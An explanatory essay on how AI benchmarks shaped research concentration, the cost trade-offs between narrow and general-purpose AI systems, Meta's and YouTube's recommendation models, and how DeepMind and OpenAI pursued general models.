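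By 2015 the best program made fewer errors than Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who had practised on the categories and got about 5 per cent wrong. The comparison favoured the programs, because the 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people never learn to tell apart. It also covered only one visual skill. The winning programs could label a photograph as probably containing a beagle, but they could not describe what the beagle was doing.

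Networks trained for the ImageNet contest, which tested one narrow task, also turned out to be useful for other jobs. To recognise a thousand kinds of object, a network has to learn to detect edges, textures and shapes that also appear in X-rays and satellite photographs. Researchers could therefore take a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on a much smaller collection of their own images. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues remembered a period when every other computer vision paper seemed to do this.

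### Fewer methods and fewer datasets

Research can narrow as more people use the same few methods and datasets, even while the systems they build become able to do more. Most evidence about the effects of benchmarks concerns the range of research and is of little use for judging what the systems can do.

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. They used words associated with five approaches to AI to estimate how the rate of publication on each had changed. The number of papers on neural networks increased enormously from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed about the same, so their share of the rapidly growing field fell. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

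Some critics partly blame benchmarks for academia's focus on defined tasks. If a researcher's career depends on having the best score, the sensible plan is to slightly modify the current best system. Other qualities of a system then count for less. Early machine learning papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a program could earn credit for learning from very little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced those graphs.

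The publication figures are good evidence that research became concentrated on one approach, but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused this. By Koch and Peterson's own account, the field used benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, and decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models all had periods of success in that time. The methods were fairly close in accuracy, so people could choose between them on other grounds. Variety collapsed when one method became much more accurate than the rest and kept improving as companies spent more on it. Benchmarks made that lead visible, and would probably have done the same for any other method that became much more accurate. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* makes a similar argument and adds that large networks are so hard to interpret that it became difficult to judge them by anything except their scores.

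In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech at a leading conference to compare deep learning to alchemy, because nobody could explain why the methods worked. Yann LeCun replied that preferring a worse method because it has a better theory is like searching for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how researchers use datasets. They took their records from Papers With Code, a largely volunteer-run catalogue of machine learning research, and looked at 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, between 2015 and 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists more often use for inequality of income. If researchers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and there are $n$ datasets, it is

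$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j} x_j}$$

with a small correction, multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, for tasks that have few datasets. A result of 0 means that researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means that they use only one of them.

The Gini coefficient for dataset use was 0.60 for the median task in 2020. A task with five datasets would have this coefficient if the most popular one accounted for 60% of uses, the next two for 15% each, and the last two for 5% each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. Another part of the study covered 43,140 dataset uses, and more than half were of datasets introduced by twelve institutions, most of them Western.

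Researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks. In half of the computer vision tasks, at least 71.9 per cent of the papers that used a dataset used one made for a different task. Researchers tested their programs on data designed for generating images in only 7.49 per cent of papers on that task. Language researchers were a partial exception, since they made more of their own datasets and their work was becoming concentrated more slowly. The catalogue covers papers from before 2015 poorly, so the study cannot show whether concentration was already rising before deep learning became dominant.

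Some concentration on a few datasets is necessary, because researchers can compare two programs only if they test them on the same data. The more serious problem is that whoever makes the popular datasets strongly influences what everyone else works on. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

The language researchers in the interview study disagreed about whether this had done harm. Some regretted the lack of money for risky ideas that did not score well immediately, and blamed it for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. One said DARPA began demanding yearly measurements under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001. Others thought measurement had saved the field from elegant ideas that did not work.

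The complaint about neural networks and Wilson's view that benchmarks rescued deep learning can both be right if they describe different periods. In 2000 neural networks had too little data and computing power to win, so a funder who followed the scores would have dropped them. In 2012 they had enough of both, and the same funder would have switched to them within a year. Benchmarks help identify a method that already works, but they give little help to one that needs another ten years. Neural network research survived until 2012 mostly because a few researchers persisted with an unfashionable idea.

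*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a more recent and broader critique by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the problems they described into nine groups. The problems include poorly documented data, test questions that leak into training data, companies that game the results, and tests that examine a model once, on text alone, when people use it repeatedly and with other software. The review included only publications that set out to criticise benchmarks, which it found by following citations from well-known examples, so it is a useful catalogue of possible problems but cannot show how common they are.

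### What a score can show about general ability

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks work well for the kind of task DARPA had in mind. The test for a speech recogniser is a sample of the practical job it does. They object to benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of much wider abilities, such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, with one room for carrots and another for things that tickle.

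Raji and colleagues criticise two benchmarks that are treated as measures of general ability. One is ImageNet, which Li later described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The other is GLUE, a set of English language tests combined into a single score. Raji and colleagues argue that no theory of vision or language determined what went into either benchmark, and that their creators mostly used what was available. A program can therefore improve its score without getting better at seeing or understanding language in general. In the terms psychologists use for intelligence tests, these benchmarks lack *construct validity*, because it is doubtful that they measure the abilities they are meant to measure.

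This is a convincing objection to treating one score as proof of general ability, but a less convincing reason to think that general ability cannot be measured at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka also borrow from the theory of psychological testing, but they think a benchmark can support a broad conclusion if researchers state the extra assumptions that conclusion requires and look for evidence on each one. For instance, to claim progress in recognising images generally, researchers would need to show that programs with better ImageNet scores also do better on other collections of images.

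Chollet's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even to a perfect set of tests. He argues that developers can give a system skill at a task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. People have to learn to play chess well, so a person's skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a program's skill is not. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires them, after allowing for how much it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the new tasks are.

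He accepts narrow tests for narrow purposes. If a company wants a program that reads postcodes, the share of postcodes it reads correctly is the right measure. He objects when researchers expect progress on such measures to add up to something more general. He points to Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, where the winning programs are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem.

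In 2019 Chollet proposed a test now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. He intended the puzzles to need only basic knowledge that all people share, such as counting and recognising objects, so that practice would help little. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original version (*Claude Opus 5*) and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the third version under the foundation's standard set-up (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

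Those scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that current models can do only what they have practised. Chollet's argument still gives a reason for caution, since developers now have a strong incentive to train their models on similar puzzles. They can also spend a lot of money on each answer. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI once spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. If intelligence is a matter of efficiency, a score is weak evidence of it unless we also know how much training and computing were used.

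### The "narrow AI trap"

Voss and Jovanović argue in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that incentives pull even committed researchers away from general intelligence. Academics need publications, companies need impressive demonstrations to attract investors, and nearly everyone wants to beat existing benchmarks. Under this pressure, researchers who meant to build a system that could solve a task for itself tend to solve the task with their own ingenuity instead. Voss and Jovanović call this the "narrow AI trap".

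Suppose a team is building a general learning program and has to show results at a chess tournament in six months. It could try to improve the program's ability to learn, with uncertain results, or add a library of openings written by a grandmaster. With the library, the program will almost certainly win more games, but it won't get better at anything else. If the team makes the same choice every six months, it will end up with a program that is specialized for chess.

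Voss and Jovanović add that an early general system would probably do badly on existing benchmarks, just as a clever child would lose to a pocket calculator at arithmetic. The history of neural networks before 2012 partly supports this.

Voss and Jovanović had an interest in this argument. Voss's company, Aigo, was developing a rival approach based on explicit concepts and continuous learning. Their companion paper, *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), describes it as the product of 20 years' work and a more direct path to AGI. Their claim that incentives have misled almost everybody else also explains why investors had put little money into approaches like theirs. They could still be right, and the trap is a plausible description of many projects. But they also thought it extremely unlikely that language models would grow into AGI with fairly minor improvements, and they included work on those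 models among the efforts that had missed the goal. On the simpler measure of how many tasks one system can do, language models have since advanced much further than any other approach, while their developers pursued benchmark scores throughout.

### From better scores to broader systems

Researchers repeatedly found that they could get better scores by training a larger network on more data. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the easiest approach because it guaranteed at least some improvement, whereas nobody could schedule an intellectual breakthrough. This suited large companies and anyone with a deadline.

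A shortage of labelled data soon limited training, since somebody had to pay for each label. Koch and Peterson trace the solution to Google in 2013, where Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues trained networks to predict words in ordinary text, which needs no labels. Training datasets could then grow far larger than ImageNet. In 2017 another group at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that handles relationships between words in a passage much better than earlier designs. A researcher who wanted the best score on a test of, say, answering questions now had good reason to start with a model trained on an enormous quantity of general text and fine-tune it for the test.

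Competition on narrow tasks encouraged people to build broad models, because a model that had already learned grammar, facts and some reasoning from general text could beat one trained only on a few thousand labelled questions. The same model could also do well on dozens of other tests. GPT-3 later made fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks.

Some benchmarks rewarded breadth directly. GLUE combined several language tasks to encourage systems that could use what they had learned on one task for another. Raji and colleagues are right that this falls well short of measuring language understanding, but a program that did only one of the tasks could not easily win. The wider the range of tasks a benchmark combines, the weaker the incentive to build a narrow system.

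Koch and Peterson criticise the monoculture but accept much of this. They write that large-scale deep learning seems to be bringing the field closer to its original dream of general AI, and that this happened because researchers concentrated on commercial tasks. Narrowing the range of methods helped widen the range of abilities, because concentrating people, money and specialised chips on one approach made it possible to find out how far it would go.

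Concentrating research on scale may not keep working. Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the cost of a training run had risen from $1 million to $100 million while the models had become perhaps twice as good. He expected the field to look for new directions only when it could get no further gains from scale. The models have improved a great deal since then, but if those gains do eventually run out, fewer people will know how to work on other approaches.

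### What universities can afford

Benchmarks attracted newcomers because the cost of entry was low, but that is no longer true at the top of the field. Suppose a university group has a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training. In a month, the server could perform about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, enough to train a language model with a few billion adjustable numbers. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take the same server about three years. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations by outside estimates, which would take the server about 200 years. A whole university with 300 of these chips could train GPT-3 in a month if it used them for nothing else, but GPT-4 would take more than five years.

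Companies also have more money to spend on the work. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Deciding which models are notable is partly a matter of judgement, and the count leaves out thousands of small academic models, but the figures are consistent with the cost of training.

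Universities still have a role in AI research. Companies publish many of their datasets and some of their models, so academics can study them and train students whom the companies later hire. Koch and Peterson see this as a form of dependence, because academic work then tends to follow questions that interest the companies. A doctoral student who fine-tunes a model released by Meta, for example, can do useful research but has no say in what Meta trained it on.

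Academics who cannot compete on size have good reason to choose problems where size matters less, such as making small models more efficient or examining large models that others have built. Several of the language researchers in the interview study said that once the easy gains from a new method are gone, work on its biases, costs and inner workings becomes more prominent, and some found this stage more interesting. More than half of the criticism of benchmarks collected by Eriksson and colleagues appeared in 2023 or later. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the price of computing may be part of the reason, but nobody has shown this, and the arrival of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 would have increased interest in testing anyway.

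Many researchers have also taken deep learning into other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) compares the growth of different techniques with that of all scientific publishing in four broad areas of research. Since 2015, deep learning has grown faster than publishing as a whole in every area. Linear and logistic regression, older statistical methods often used to estimate how much each factor contributes to an outcome, have stagnated or fallen behind.

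The common task method has spread to other fields, and researchers have set up benchmarks for weather forecasting, medical images, new materials and brain activity. Biologists were using the method long before deep learning. Since 1994 they have run CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold beat every earlier method at CASP, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

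AlphaFold came from a rich company, but many scientific problems are small enough for a university to work on. A chemist with a few thousand measurements and one graphics chip can train a model to predict how well one kind of material conducts heat, and can publish the result if the model scores well. The chemist has no reason to make the model do anything else.

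## When is it cheaper to build a system for one task?

An organisation that needs AI for a particular task can build a narrow system or adapt a general-purpose model. The narrow system usually costs less to run because it can be much smaller, but with a general-purpose model the organisation doesn't have to start again for each new task. Which is cheaper depends mostly on how many tasks there are, how often people will use a system for each one, and who pays for the general-purpose model.

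### The costs of each approach

Suppose there are *n* tasks, and people will use a system *q* times for each of them. Building a separate narrow system for every task costs

$$n(F + qc)$$

where *F* is the cost of building one narrow system and *c* is the cost of running it once. Building one general-purpose model for all the tasks costs

$$G + n(A + qd)$$

where *G* is the cost of building the model, *A* is the cost of adapting it to one task, and *d* is the cost of running it once.

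Assume for now that both approaches do the work equally well. Adapting the general-purpose model to a task, instead of building a new system, saves *F* − *A*. Running it then costs an extra *q*(*d* − *c*). The general-purpose model is cheaper overall if the net savings on all the tasks add up to more than it cost to build:

$$n\left[(F - A) - q(d - c)\right] > G$$

Suppose a narrow system costs $2 million to build and 0.1 cents per run, while a general-purpose model costs $1 billion to build, $100,000 to adapt to each task and 1 cent per run. Adapting the general-purpose model saves $1.9 million per task up front, but each run costs 0.9 cents more, so the number of tasks needed to repay the $1 billion depends on how often people run the model on each task.

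| Uses per task | Extra running cost per task | Net saving per task | Tasks needed to repay $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $9,000 | $1,891,000 | About 529 |
| 100 million | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 million | $1,800,000 | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| More than about 211 million | More than $1,900,000 | None | No number is enough |

Above about 211 million uses per task, the narrow systems are cheaper, however many tasks there are and whatever the general-purpose model costs to build. For a task with a billion uses, the narrow system would cost $3 million in total, while the adapted model would cost $10.1 million even if the general-purpose model were free.

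The limit depends heavily on the other costs. If running the general-purpose model cost a fifth of a cent per use, the limit would rise to 1.9 billion uses. If a narrow system cost $200,000 to build instead of $2 million, it would fall to about 11 million.

Building costs also tend to recur. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, described neural networks as "tied to the task they perform", with only rare and partial exceptions. They noted that a trained network can become obsolete, and that correcting and retraining it takes time, programming effort and computing power. A fraud detector may need this every time criminals change their methods. An owner who has to rebuild it every year needs the 211 million uses every year to justify the cost. Their description still fits many networks that companies train for one job, though it did not fit GPT-3.

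Sharing a general-purpose model saves the most money when nearly all the work is common to every task. In an extreme case, automating any one task, such as translating, driving or stacking boxes, might cost $1 trillion with a separate system. A general system might cost $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task would cost $1 trillion either way, but each further task would cost another $1 trillion with a separate system and only $1 billion with the general one. A hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion with separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the general one.

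If companies built a separate system for each task, they would automate the most profitable tasks first and work slowly through the rest of the economy. Companies that built a general system would wait a long time to automate the first task, then automate many others quickly.

The saving in this example depends heavily on adaptation being cheap. A driverless car needs sensors, road tests and a regulator's approval, none of which come with a model trained on text. If each adaptation cost $900 billion, the general approach would save only about 9 per cent on a hundred tasks.

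### Who pays for the general-purpose model

Most organisations don't pay the full cost of building a general-purpose model, because they rent one from a developer that spreads the cost over all its customers. The threshold of 529 tasks matters to the developer, but a customer with only one task may still find renting much cheaper.

In the same illustration, suppose 10,000 customers each use the model a million times. Spreading $1 billion over 10 billion uses adds 10 cents to the cost of each, so the developer breaks even at a price of 11 cents. Each customer pays $210,000, including adaptation, instead of about $2 million for a narrow system.

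A customer with much heavier use might still prefer its own system. At 11 cents a use, building becomes cheaper after about 17 million uses, far below the limit of 211 million. When everyone pays the same price per use, the heaviest users pay the most towards the developer's costs, so they have the strongest reason to leave. The developer can offer them discounts, but must then recover more of the $1 billion from everyone else.

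A company can also use a general-purpose model to make a narrow one through *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The company can then run the small model for each use instead of the large one. If distillation cost $300,000 and each use of the small model cost a tenth of a cent, a billion uses would cost $1.3 million including distillation, less than half the cost of building the narrow system from scratch. Heavy use therefore favours a narrow product, but some of the training behind that product may still be general.

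### Other reasons to specialise or generalise

Researchers have often found it easier to build two systems that each do one task well than one system that does both. For instance, a program that plays one Atari video game well has been easier to make than one that plays them all. The cells of large animals also specialise, as do workers in a complex economy.

The reasons for workers to specialise apply less well to software. A person needs years to learn a trade and can do only one job at a time, so it makes sense for different people to learn different trades. Developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost and run the copies on different jobs. A better reason for software to specialise is that a large model uses computing power on every request, even if the request needs very little of what the model has learned.

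*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a forum post, gives several more reasons to build narrow systems. The first is that most companies using machine learning use simple models, because a competent data scientist would not choose a sophisticated model where a simpler one would do. The post gives no figures for this, and it seems to predate cheap rented models, since it treats a billion adjustable numbers as a lot, but the principle is still sensible. A shop forecasting next week's milk sales may need only a few years of sales records and a simple statistical formula.

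The same post argues that larger models bring diminishing returns. If a model's error were proportional to its size raised to the power of −0.1, for example, doubling the size would reduce the error by about 7 per cent. Each further doubling would cost more and remove less error. Whether a larger model is worthwhile depends on how much money the remaining errors cost. The post concedes that a small advantage can be extremely profitable in some markets, since the best search engine may earn many times more than the second best.

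Testing is another cost. A narrow system's developers can run a fixed set of tests for its few tasks before releasing each new version. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do any task. A customer who needs a general-purpose model for only one job can avoid much of this problem by testing the model on that job alone, but may have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

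The cost formulas also leave out some good reasons to prefer a general system. Sometimes there is too little data to build a narrow one at any price. Some languages have very few translated texts, so a system trained only on those texts will translate badly. A system also trained on other languages can use what the languages have in common. Its developers may still fine-tune it for a single language.

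An organisation may not know which tasks it will have next year. It can commission a narrow system for each new task, but this takes time, and some of the tasks will turn out to be temporary. A general-purpose model is already available when an unexpected task arises.

Narrow systems that work together also need coordination. A company might use one system to transcribe a customer's phone call, another to translate it and a third to summarise it. If each got 95 per cent of calls right and their mistakes were independent, about 86 per cent of calls would get through all three without a mistake. Somebody would also have to repair the connections when one of the systems changed. A single model could remove those connections, though it might make other mistakes.

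General-purpose language models are also easy to use. To translate a sentence with a narrow service, a programmer has to learn that service's commands, then different ones for the next service. With a language model, anyone can describe the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples. Adapting the model to a task can then take only as long as writing a paragraph, instead of costing $100,000. This makes it worthwhile to automate even tasks that come up only a few dozen times, for which no one would build a special system.

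### Advertising at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a strong reason to build AI for a specific job. It earned $196.2 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* (2026). That was about 98 per cent of the $200.97 billion in total revenue that Meta (2026) reported for the year.

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software chooses a few ads from an enormous stock. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the person is to click or to make a *conversion*, the advertisers' term for doing what they want after the click, such as buying something. *LLM Retrieval for Stable and Predictable Ad Recommendations* (2026) describes accurate prediction of clicks or conversions as the traditional focus of advertising systems.

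The objective is much like the spam filter's, except that the model predicts clicks instead of spam. Meta often reports its models' quality as *normalised entropy*, where lower is better. This is the average prediction penalty divided by the average penalty for guessing the overall click rate every time.

Better predictions are worth money because they change which ad appears. In a simplified auction where advertisers pay only for conversions, the expected income from an ad is the price of a conversion multiplied by its probability. An ad that pays $20 with a probability of 0.1 per cent is worth 2 cents, while one that pays $5 with a probability of 0.5 per cent is worth 2.5 cents. If the software wrongly estimates the first probability at 0.15 per cent, it will value that ad at 3 cents and show it instead of the second. This mistake costs half a cent on average, and the software could make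 it in billions of auctions.

Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that advertising systems have to rank thousands of ads within milliseconds and process millions of candidates a second. Even at one million a second, a system would pass the earlier illustration's limit of 211 million uses in three and a half minutes. If each use cost an extra 0.9 cents, the bill would be about $284 billion a year, more than Meta's entire revenue. Scoring an ad actually costs a tiny fraction of a cent, but even small differences in cost matter at this volume.

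Speed is another constraint. In a post about its Adaptive Ranking Model, Meta (2026) notes that people wait seconds for a chatbot, but an ad has to be ready in less than a second. The company also calls simply buying more hardware to run larger models "economically unsustainable".

Meta can measure the value of small improvements unusually well. It can randomly assign people to an old or a new model and compare how often they click or buy. Suppose one ad showing in a hundred leads to a conversion, and a new model raises that rate by 3 per cent, to 1.03 in a hundred. With about 5.5 million independent showings in each group, the difference would be five times the typical chance variation. Meta's platforms handle billions of ad interactions every day, so it could collect that much data quickly. A shop with 10,000 visitors in each group could not distinguish the same improvement from luck.

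Meta (2025) credits its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) with increasing ad conversions by 5 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. More conversions may not mean more revenue for Meta, because an advertiser with a fixed budget may get more sales for the same money. But 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue was almost $2 billion, so even a very small increase in revenue could pay for a large team and a lot of computing.

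Meta's recent results are consistent with this, although they cannot show how much of the growth came from AI. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26 per cent from a year earlier. ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10 per cent more ads and that the average price of an ad rose 14 per cent. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said AI investments were already producing significant extra advertising revenue, but she had a reason to emphasise the benefits because she was also defending a plan to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. The conversion figures also come from Meta, in posts by its engineers that omit the experimental details an outsider would need to check them.

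### One large model and hundreds of small ones

Meta combines the two approaches in the cost formulas. It trains one very large model, GEM, on people's behaviour across its apps and uses it to improve hundreds of smaller models that choose ads in particular places. The smaller models are trained partly to imitate GEM's predictions, and some reuse parts of GEM directly. Meta can therefore spread GEM's cost over hundreds of advertising uses, while the models that handle each request remain relatively cheap and fast.

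Distillation is harder here than in the earlier example because people's behaviour keeps changing. By the time a small model learns from GEM's predictions, some of those predictions are out of date. Meta adds a small component that corrects them using the latest clicks and purchases. Meta also keeps training GEM on new data.

Building such a system costs far more than $2 million. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes training GEM on several thousand advanced graphics chips, using four times as much computation as a year earlier. GEM has trillions of adjustable numbers in lookup tables that store information about things such as users and ads, and billions more in the network that combines this information.

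Meta's engineers wrote their own training software because they could not simply reuse what others had written for language models. People's activity histories vary from hundreds of items to tens of thousands, and filling out the short ones to match the longest would waste up to half the computing power. Very few companies would earn enough from slightly better ad predictions to justify writing their own software.

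Meta has also found ways to use larger models to select ads. Its older systems processed each person-ad pair separately, so they repeated much of the work on the person's history. The Adaptive Ranking Model does that work once per request and shares the result among all the candidate ads. If processing the history takes 100 units of computation and assessing an ad takes one, a thousand candidates would require 101,000 units under the old method and 1,100 under the new one.

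The software also chooses a simpler or more complex model depending on the request. Meta introduced the system on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025 and reports a 3 per cent increase in conversions and a 5 per cent increase in click-through rate among the people it targeted.

A newer design described in *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* does more of the computation in advance. A large model processes thousands of a person's past actions and stores a compact summary. When the person opens the app, a faster model combines the summary with recent activity and the available ads. Only the faster model has to meet the strict time limit, so Meta can enlarge the first without making people wait.

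Meta found that each doubling of computation improved prediction by a roughly constant amount, similar to the pattern for language models. Together with other changes, the design contributed to increases in conversions of 6 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent on Facebook. These figures are cumulative, so they may overlap with the gains Meta reported for GEM in 2025.

### Are the newest ranking systems becoming broader?

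Meta's ranking systems are becoming broader within advertising. GEM uses what it learns from video ads on Instagram to improve predictions on Facebook, but keeps separate objectives for different places and advertisers. Meta designed the newer two-stage system so that engineers could extend it to any ad-ranking task with little adaptation. Meta also hopes to eventually rank ads and ordinary posts with one model.

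Meta calls GEM a foundation model, but it is not general-purpose. It only predicts how people will respond to things on a screen, and its training would not let it translate a letter, for example. Its growth shows that combining related tasks can be worthwhile even for a company whose main product depends on one kind of prediction.

General-purpose language models have entered advertising mostly through tasks other than deciding who sees an ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Meta tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can edit or ignore. The number of times the model has to run probably explains much of this. A language model can write an ad once, and Facebook can then show it a million times. Using the same model to decide whether each person should see the ad would require at least a million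 runs, and many more if most of the people considered never saw it.

Language models can also help when an ad is too new to have a record of clicks. For example, they can recognise from the ad's words or pictures that it offers running shoes, and Meta's ranking system can then compare it with older ads for similar products. This is a small example of the argument that general models are useful when data is scarce.

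*Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) describes another limited role for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned an openly available model to predict which advertisers a person was likely to respond to, and fed those predictions into a large working ad system. They deliberately did not use the model to rank the ads. They reported improvements, but wrote that large, demonstrable benefits from language models in ad recommendation were still relatively rare.

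Google has gone further on YouTube by adapting a small version of its general-purpose Gemini model to recommend videos (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025, *PLUM*). Google gave each video a short code based on its content and on which videos people tend to watch together. It then trained Gemini on viewing histories, titles, descriptions and transcripts so that the model learned to connect the codes with ordinary language. Finally, it fine-tuned the model to produce the code of the next video a person would click on, favouring clicks that scored well on a measure of user experience.

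The team compared this Gemini-based model with YouTube's best existing system for finding promising videos, which other software then ranks. The existing system kept most of its adjustable numbers in large tables of individual videos. In live tests, the team gave both systems the same number of additional places in the pool of suggestions. The Gemini-based model produced 0.80 per cent more views of long videos and 0.39 per cent more of short ones than the existing system. The number of engaged users rose by only 0.07 per cent and 0.28 per cent respectively, though even changes this small can matter to a service with billions of users.

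Training the adapted model also took less than 55 per cent of the computation needed to train the existing system. It used more computation per example, but it learned from about 250 million examples a day instead of several billion. A system built for one task is therefore not always cheaper. However, the comparison seems to leave out the original training of Gemini, and it does not include the computation needed to make each recommendation.

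He and colleagues also tested how much Gemini's general training helped. They trained four versions of the model and measured how often the correct video appeared among each version's first ten suggestions.

| Starting point | Without the intermediate training on YouTube data | With the intermediate training on YouTube data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

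All four versions received the final fine-tuning. Starting from Gemini improved the score by 0.04 without the intermediate YouTube training but by only 0.01 with it, and some of that 0.01 could be ordinary variation between training runs. The intermediate training helped more than Gemini did, which suggests that general knowledge adds less when a company has huge amounts of data about its own task.

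A company starting from scratch would probably not build Gemini for an improvement of that size. But Google had already built it for other products, so YouTube only had to justify the cost of adapting and running it.

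## Why did a few companies build general models instead?

DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build general intelligence when hardly any customer would have paid for it, and they found backers who could wait years for a product. Their early systems were mostly narrow. The general models came after 2017, when researchers found that a network trained to predict ordinary text could use what it learned on many other tasks, and large revenues came later still.

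### Founders and patient money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk Hassabis gave that August, at a conference near San Francisco, on ways to build AGI. IBTimes UK reported that he later called the company "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", with the aim to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". Deccan Herald contrasted this with the narrow systems most of the field was building. Hassabis wanted one flexible set of algorithms that could learn any task from raw data.

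DeepMind's first investors included Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune in internet companies, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind kept losing money for years, including about £477 million in 2019, when its parent company also wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. Google could afford these losses because of its advertising income, so narrow systems that chose ads helped pay for research into general ones.

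OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its founding announcement, it described the AI of the day as impressive but narrow. It said people had once hoped that solving tasks such as chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but the solutions had turned out to be much less general. Deep learning seemed more promising because the same methods worked on images, speech and translation. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel pledged $1 billion, although OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

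By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the most impressive systems used the most computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars, more than it could raise from donations. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The company had about 100 employees and no commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

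Very few investors would accept those terms. A hospital that wanted a program to read X-rays, or a venture fund that had to return its investors' money in ten years, could not wait for AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI depended on funding from a handful of rich people and from technology companies with large profits from other businesses.

### A general aim pursued through games

DeepMind tested its ideas on games, which have a clear score and are easy for a program to practise millions of times. Google DeepMind describes how one early program, DQN, learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. It reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. It made no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring at all.

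DeepMind's researchers used a general method, with the same design and settings for every game. But they trained a new network for each game, so every system they produced was narrow, and a network that had mastered *Breakout* could not play *Pong*.

Later programs made the method more general. AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading Go players, learned first from human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. MuZero learned without being given the rules. Google DeepMind says these successors later helped compress YouTube videos and find more efficient computer algorithms. But someone still had to define a score and train a separate network for each game, so a company with a thousand tasks would have needed a thousand training runs.

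OpenAI started in much the same way. It spent years on a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019, and on a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube. People at both laboratories had a general aim, but like the rest of the field, they chose defined tasks because they could tell whether they were making progress.

### Pre-training on text

A cheaper way to make models general was *pre-training*, which means training a network on a large body of broad data before adapting it to a task. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. They found that a single number inside the network tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had labelled the reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but tracking this helped the network predict the text.

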